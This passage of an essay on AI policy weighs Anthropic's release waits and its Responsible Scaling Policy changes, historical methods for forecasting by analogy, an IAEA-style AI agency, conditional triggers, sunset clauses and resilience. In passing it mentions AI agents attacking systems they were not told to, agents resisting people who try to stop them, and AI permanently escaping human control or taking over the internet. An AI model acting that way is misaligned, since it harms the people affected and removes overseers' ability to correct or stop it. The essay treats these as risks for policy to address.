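The 14-day wait could have a larger effect. If Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates don't independently confirm Lifland's. All these figures depend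 on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up research.

These delays, even the 60-day wait, are still far short of the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. But the six-week delay was also meant to improve security. Thieves who stole the weights of a powerful model could run it without any safeguards, so better security might prevent a disaster even if it barely changed when dangerous models arrived. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the six weeks improved security.

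Tech Trenches makes this point forcefully. Anthropic set the original date, announced the delay and will decide when the work is good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. These measures would not satisfy Adler's demand for pacing that others can verify. One reason to believe the delay happened is that Anthropic disclosed it on 26 October in its share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

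The newsletter also accuses Anthropic of issuing its warnings close to product launches and fundraising, though it concedes that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because these events were so frequent. Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, published the prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first pacing essay to the second, 69 fell within 11 days of one of those events, so a warning issued on a random date would probably have attracted the same suspicion.

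A leaked draft bill is more awkward for Anthropic. In October the press revealed that the company had been promoting the bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government would have needed a judge's permission to halt a model, and could have asked for it only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic official soon said the company would revise the wording on state laws, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The company may have changed its mind after criticism, or it may have been asking for weaker rules in private than in public.

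Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants more caution, thinks the companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also asks for a clearer answer on a pause, which Amodei called both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz argues that if Amodei's only objection is that China would continue, he should accept a pause that included China. If Amodei would oppose even that, he needs a much stronger argument that companies can build AI safely.

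Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Amodei fears that authoritarian governments would build advanced AI first, and nobody knows whether China would respond to an American pause by negotiating or by catching up. But the extra year or two that Amodei wants would be hard to get without relying on China, because he thinks the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Unless export controls slow China down considerably, the United States would have to either give up its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

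## Methods for using history with fewer errors

In 1986 Richard Neustadt, who had investigated the swine flu programme, and the historian Ernest May published *Thinking in Time*, a book of exercises meant to stop officials from acting on the first historical comparison that comes to mind. Researchers have since tested ways of using past cases to make better forecasts, and others have looked for policies that do reasonably well even if the forecast is wrong.

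### Testing an analogy before using it

*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises the exercises. Officials first sort what they believe about the situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. When someone offers an analogy, the officials list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one. May thought that anyone who couldn't find at least three of each should keep talking. Before deciding, the officials ask what new evidence would change their minds.

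The lists help only if people also make them for the analogies they like, as McGeorge Bundy failed to do for Korea in 1965.

Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and his advisers considered comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade and dropped them. They kept a comparison between a surprise American air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. The case is encouraging, but it can't show how much the exercises help, because it is a single well-run crisis chosen in hindsight, it took place 24 years before the book appeared, and it ended peacefully partly through luck. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, Neustadt and May promised only marginal improvement.

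### An agency for AI

Sam Altman's proposal for an AI version of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, is a good case to try the exercises on. The claim is that AI needs an agency like the one for nuclear energy, and sorting the beliefs behind it might give something like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have broken into real systems that nobody told them to attack | Whether AI could permanently escape human control | The largest training runs are the main source of danger |
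| Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips | Whether inspectors could tell what those chips are doing | Dangerous models will go on needing that many chips |
| The United States and China have begun to set up a hotline for AI incidents | Whether either country would admit foreign inspectors | The IAEA is a large part of the reason so few countries have the bomb |

The right-hand column deserves the most attention, because people who hold these beliefs may not notice that they are assumptions.

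AI and nuclear technology have three obvious similarities. Both can do harm across borders, both have civilian and military uses, and both depend on scarce equipment from a few suppliers. They also differ in at least three ways. Private companies lead the development of AI, anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. The last difference matters most. IAEA inspectors can weigh and measure nuclear material, and a country that diverts some of it has to explain the shortfall, but inspectors would learn much less from counting chips.

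In a short guide to the method, NASA advises people to ask "What is the story?" before they ask what the problem is. The IAEA's story begins in 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to spread peaceful nuclear power, so countries that accepted inspections could expect help with reactors in return. For decades the inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, and governments later gave the agency wider powers. An AI agency would therefore need something to offer its members and the authority to look for undeclared data centres.

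This leaves a narrower claim, that an agency could verify an agreed limit on training if dangerous models keep needing many chips and inspectors can check how those chips are used. Stating the claim this way also makes clear which facts should change people's minds. If somebody trained a dangerous model on a few hundred ordinary chips, supporters of inspection would need another plan. Sceptics would lose one of their best objections if engineers showed that they could check a data centre's work without seeing its secrets.

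### The question nobody answered in 1976

Neustadt and May call the request for such facts "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a professor of public health. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of the report that Neustadt wrote with Harvey Fineberg, describes how Alexander came to ask it. On 10 March 1976 he was one of the experts advising David Sencer, head of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), on swine flu. He asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

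Most of the experts put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they kept these numbers to themselves. In his memo to his superiors, Sencer wrote of "a strong possibility".

*Reflections*, a later chapter, helps explain why people whose estimates differed tenfold agreed so easily. Reuel Stallones, another of the experts, described the committee's reasoning as a table with four cells, much like the one that sorts heeded warnings from false alarms. In his table, public health suffered only if a pandemic came and there was no vaccination programme. An unnecessary programme counted as harmless. If a precaution does no harm, the threshold for action is zero, so a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic justifies acting as much as a 20 per cent chance does.

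Neustadt and Fineberg found that doctors disliked putting numbers on their judgments, so they recommended Alexander's question as the next best thing. They also wanted officials to publish all the assumptions behind a decision so people could check them later. In 1976 those assumptions included one dose per person and no need for a new liability law. Children's doses turned out to be a problem, and Congress had to pass a liability law after all.

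### Several reference classes

Suppose an official wants to know how long it would take to create an AI inspection agency. If she looks only at the IAEA, she will find that it opened less than four years after Eisenhower proposed it. But negotiators spent more than a decade on the treaty banning chemical weapons, whose inspectors started work in 1997, and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectorate. If she looks instead at bodies that set industry safety standards, she will find that the International Civil Aviation Organization was fully operating by 1947, after countries signed its founding convention in 1944.

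The spread is useful because governments seem to create agencies faster when managing an industry than when limiting weapons, so she should find out which of these they think AI resembles. She can also combine the classes. If the weapons treaties suggest a 10 per cent chance of an agency within three years, the industrial bodies suggest 60 per cent, and she gives the treaties three times as much weight, her estimate is about 22 per cent.

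Often she won't need to settle on a number. If a policy is worthwhile at both 10 and 60 per cent, the choice of class doesn't affect the decision. If it is worthwhile only at 60, she knows that her decision depends on the comparison with civil aviation, and she can examine that comparison more closely.

### What an hour of training can do

The best evidence that people can learn to reason this way comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some volunteers to receive training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The training took about 45 minutes, and one version taught volunteers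 to consider reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

The tournament used Brier scores, which measure how far a forecast was from what happened, so lower scores are better. For a yes-or-no question, the scorer squares the error on each of the two outcomes and adds the results. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5.

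In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed all four years. In the first year, untrained volunteers averaged 0.42, and those trained in probability averaged 0.38. Across the four years, training improved scores by between 6 and 12 per cent. A forecaster who always gave the likelier outcome a 70 per cent chance, and was right 70 per cent of the time, would average 0.42. To average 0.38, she would need to give it a chance of just under 75 per cent and be right that often. The gain is modest, but remarkable for training that took less than an hour.

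In the fourth year, trained volunteers could tick a box to show which of ten principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. The advice about political leaders and institutions made no clear difference. This part of the evidence is weaker because volunteers chose when to use each principle and may have looked for comparison classes when they were easy to find.

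Mellers and colleagues found that people assigned to teams forecast better than people who worked alone, and that the top 2 per cent of forecasters from the first year did better still when they worked together in the second.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested analogies more directly by asking experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgment were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar cases, rated how similar each was and noted how it had ended, and an administrator turned their answers into forecasts. These were right 46 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 60 per cent for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though these experts may have known more to begin with. Collaboration didn't help in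 this study, perhaps because the experts didn't share news for months as the tournament teams did.

All of this evidence is about fairly ordinary events. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days in the first two years. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10 and 90 per cent. An AI catastrophe might be much less likely than that and years away, and testing skill at such low probabilities takes a long time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to events that actually have a 3 per cent chance. There is a 40 per cent chance that none of her first 30 events will happen, in which case she would look competent. But if the threshold for acting were 2 per cent, her mistake would lead to the wrong decision every time.

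Events that seem unprecedented sometimes have partial precedents. Chang and colleagues point out that comparison classes were useful even for events some people called unique, such as a Greek exit from the euro. A forecaster can split a question about AI into parts and find base rates for some of them, such as how quickly companies repair known security flaws. For other parts, such as whether AI agents would resist people who tried to stop them, she will still have to make an estimate without a base rate.

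### Commitments that depend on test results

When nobody can estimate a danger well, officials can decide in advance what evidence would make them act. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have made the swine flu vaccine but waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size, before injecting anyone. Sceptical state officials told them that their states could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of seeing the virus again.

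A trigger is useful only if people can notice the evidence and respond before serious harm occurs. Sencer's staff had rejected waiting because they feared flu would spread too fast. The vaccine takes two weeks to protect people, whereas flu makes them ill within days. If infections had doubled every three days, as they did early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and nothing slowed them, an outbreak would have doubled 20 times in two months, growing about a millionfold. The World Health Organization did choose to wait and see in 1976. *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010) traces that decision largely to a shortage of vaccine production in many countries, and criticises its reliance on uneven surveillance.

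AI companies have tried the same approach. Anthropic (2026) explains that it built its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, around "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for instance at helping to make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

To meet the standard in its own policy, Anthropic developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it introduced the stricter safeguards. It says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it took the cautious course. But these safeguards placed a reasonable burden on the company, so this was a fairly easy test of its resolve.

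Until February 2026, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't keep the risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that the version released that month dropped this commitment and turned some of the strictest security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It defended the change mainly by arguing that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

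Anthropic also found that evidence could be unclear and late. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. That problem has probably become worse, since Anthropic released two models seven weeks apart in the autumn of 2026.

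Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. One of the old thresholds was an AI model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The February version replaced it with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic used a different baseline, so it doesn't show whether the company has crossed the new threshold. Even with the right baseline, a range as wide as METR's would make that hard to tell.

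Williams and Freund add that if reaching a trigger imposes burdens on a company, the company has a reason not to admit it has reached it. They also note that a footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them, so the commitment was always weaker than it looked. Many people had taken it as binding. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was.

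Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their view is fair to Anthropic, but it is also a strong argument against relying on voluntary triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was the sixth version in under three years. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, and Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to review their plans regularly. But the company bound by the trigger also decides when to change it. A law could give that decision to someone else. It could also set triggers early enough to leave time for a response, though earlier triggers would cause more false alarms.

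### Rules that expire and rules that produce evidence

Governments can guard against a lasting overreaction by putting an end date on a rule. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends such sunset clauses for AI laws, along with a duty to collect data on whether the laws work. He cites legislators in Utah and Washington who want companion chatbots to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether this would help, and it might teach people to ignore more important notices. If the rule had an end date, legislators would have to decide whether to renew it, and with good data they could judge whether it had helped.

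A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Congress also set an end date for 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An end date therefore doesn't ensure that a useful rule survives or that an excessive one ends. It suits a domestic rule whose value will become clear within a few years, but would suit a treaty with China less well, since neither country would give up much for limits that might soon lapse.

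Rules that require companies to produce evidence can reduce both errors at once. Suppose an official faces 100 possible dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of being real. A precaution against each one costs 1 unit and prevents 20 units of loss if the danger is real, so on average she breaks even whether she acts on all of them or none. If a test detects 80 per cent of real dangers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of false ones, it will on average flag 4 of the 5 real dangers and 9.5 of the 95 false ones. Acting only on those costs 13.5 units and prevents 80 units of loss, a net gain of 66.5 units before the cost of testing. Testing is therefore worthwhile if each test costs less than about two-thirds of a unit.

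Companies may not produce this evidence unless they have to. A company that looks hard for dangers creates a record that critics and courts can use against it, as happened with Meta's survey of teenagers, while a competitor that doesn't look has nothing to disclose. A rule that applies to every frontier company removes that disadvantage. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

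Anthropic's revised policy also commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund think this makes up for part of what the company dropped, but they point out that Anthropic still judges its own progress, decides what to redact and needs an outside review only in narrow circumstances. Embedded evaluators could check more of this if the company doesn't choose what they see.

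### Resilience and its limits

Some defences are worth having whichever side is right about AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on research into coping with AI's dangers, gives the example of a city that can restart its power grid after a cyberattack. The same preparations would help after a storm or an attack by human hackers.

Suppose precautions against a long blackout cost 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of loss if one happened. They are then worth buying if the chance of a blackout is above 5 per cent. If the chance from other causes is 4.8 per cent, a sceptic who thinks AI adds only half a percentage point should still pay for them. Someone who thinks AI adds 10 points will want them more, but the two can agree to buy them without first agreeing on how much risk AI adds.

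Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calling resilience the most neglected defence and saying it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, making one company's models safe or keeping the best models out of the wrong hands will not be enough, because somebody will eventually misuse another model. They still regard alignment as part of the answer.

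They criticise many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, for assuming that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle in society. They also fault those critics for concentrating on slowing AI down, and other people for treating existing institutions as fixed and wanting technology to fit around them. In their view, institutions need serious reform to absorb the changes AI brings.

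Their explanation of why resilience matters is persuasive for misuse and accidents, but less so for a permanent loss of control, because a society can recover only if people are still in charge. A city can restart its grid after an attack, but not if AI systems keep attacking it and nobody can stop them.

How much this matters depends on the probability of permanently losing control of AI. Suppose that losing control would do 5,000 units of damage, and that there is also a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster that does 50 units but leaves people able to rebuild. Somebody who puts the chance of losing control at 0.01 per cent expects to lose 5 units from the recoverable disaster and 0.5 from loss of control. Preparations that removed four-fifths of the recoverable damage would save 4 of those 5.5 units. Somebody who puts the chance at 1 per cent expects to lose 55 units in all, of which the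 same preparations would save only 4.

Defenders of resilience can reply that it also makes losing control less likely. Better-protected computers, for example, are harder for AI agents to hijack. This reply is good, but it depends on finishing the work in time. Power companies and hospitals can take years to replace old equipment, and Amodei thought agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so people who favor resilience may have their own reason to want slower AI progress.
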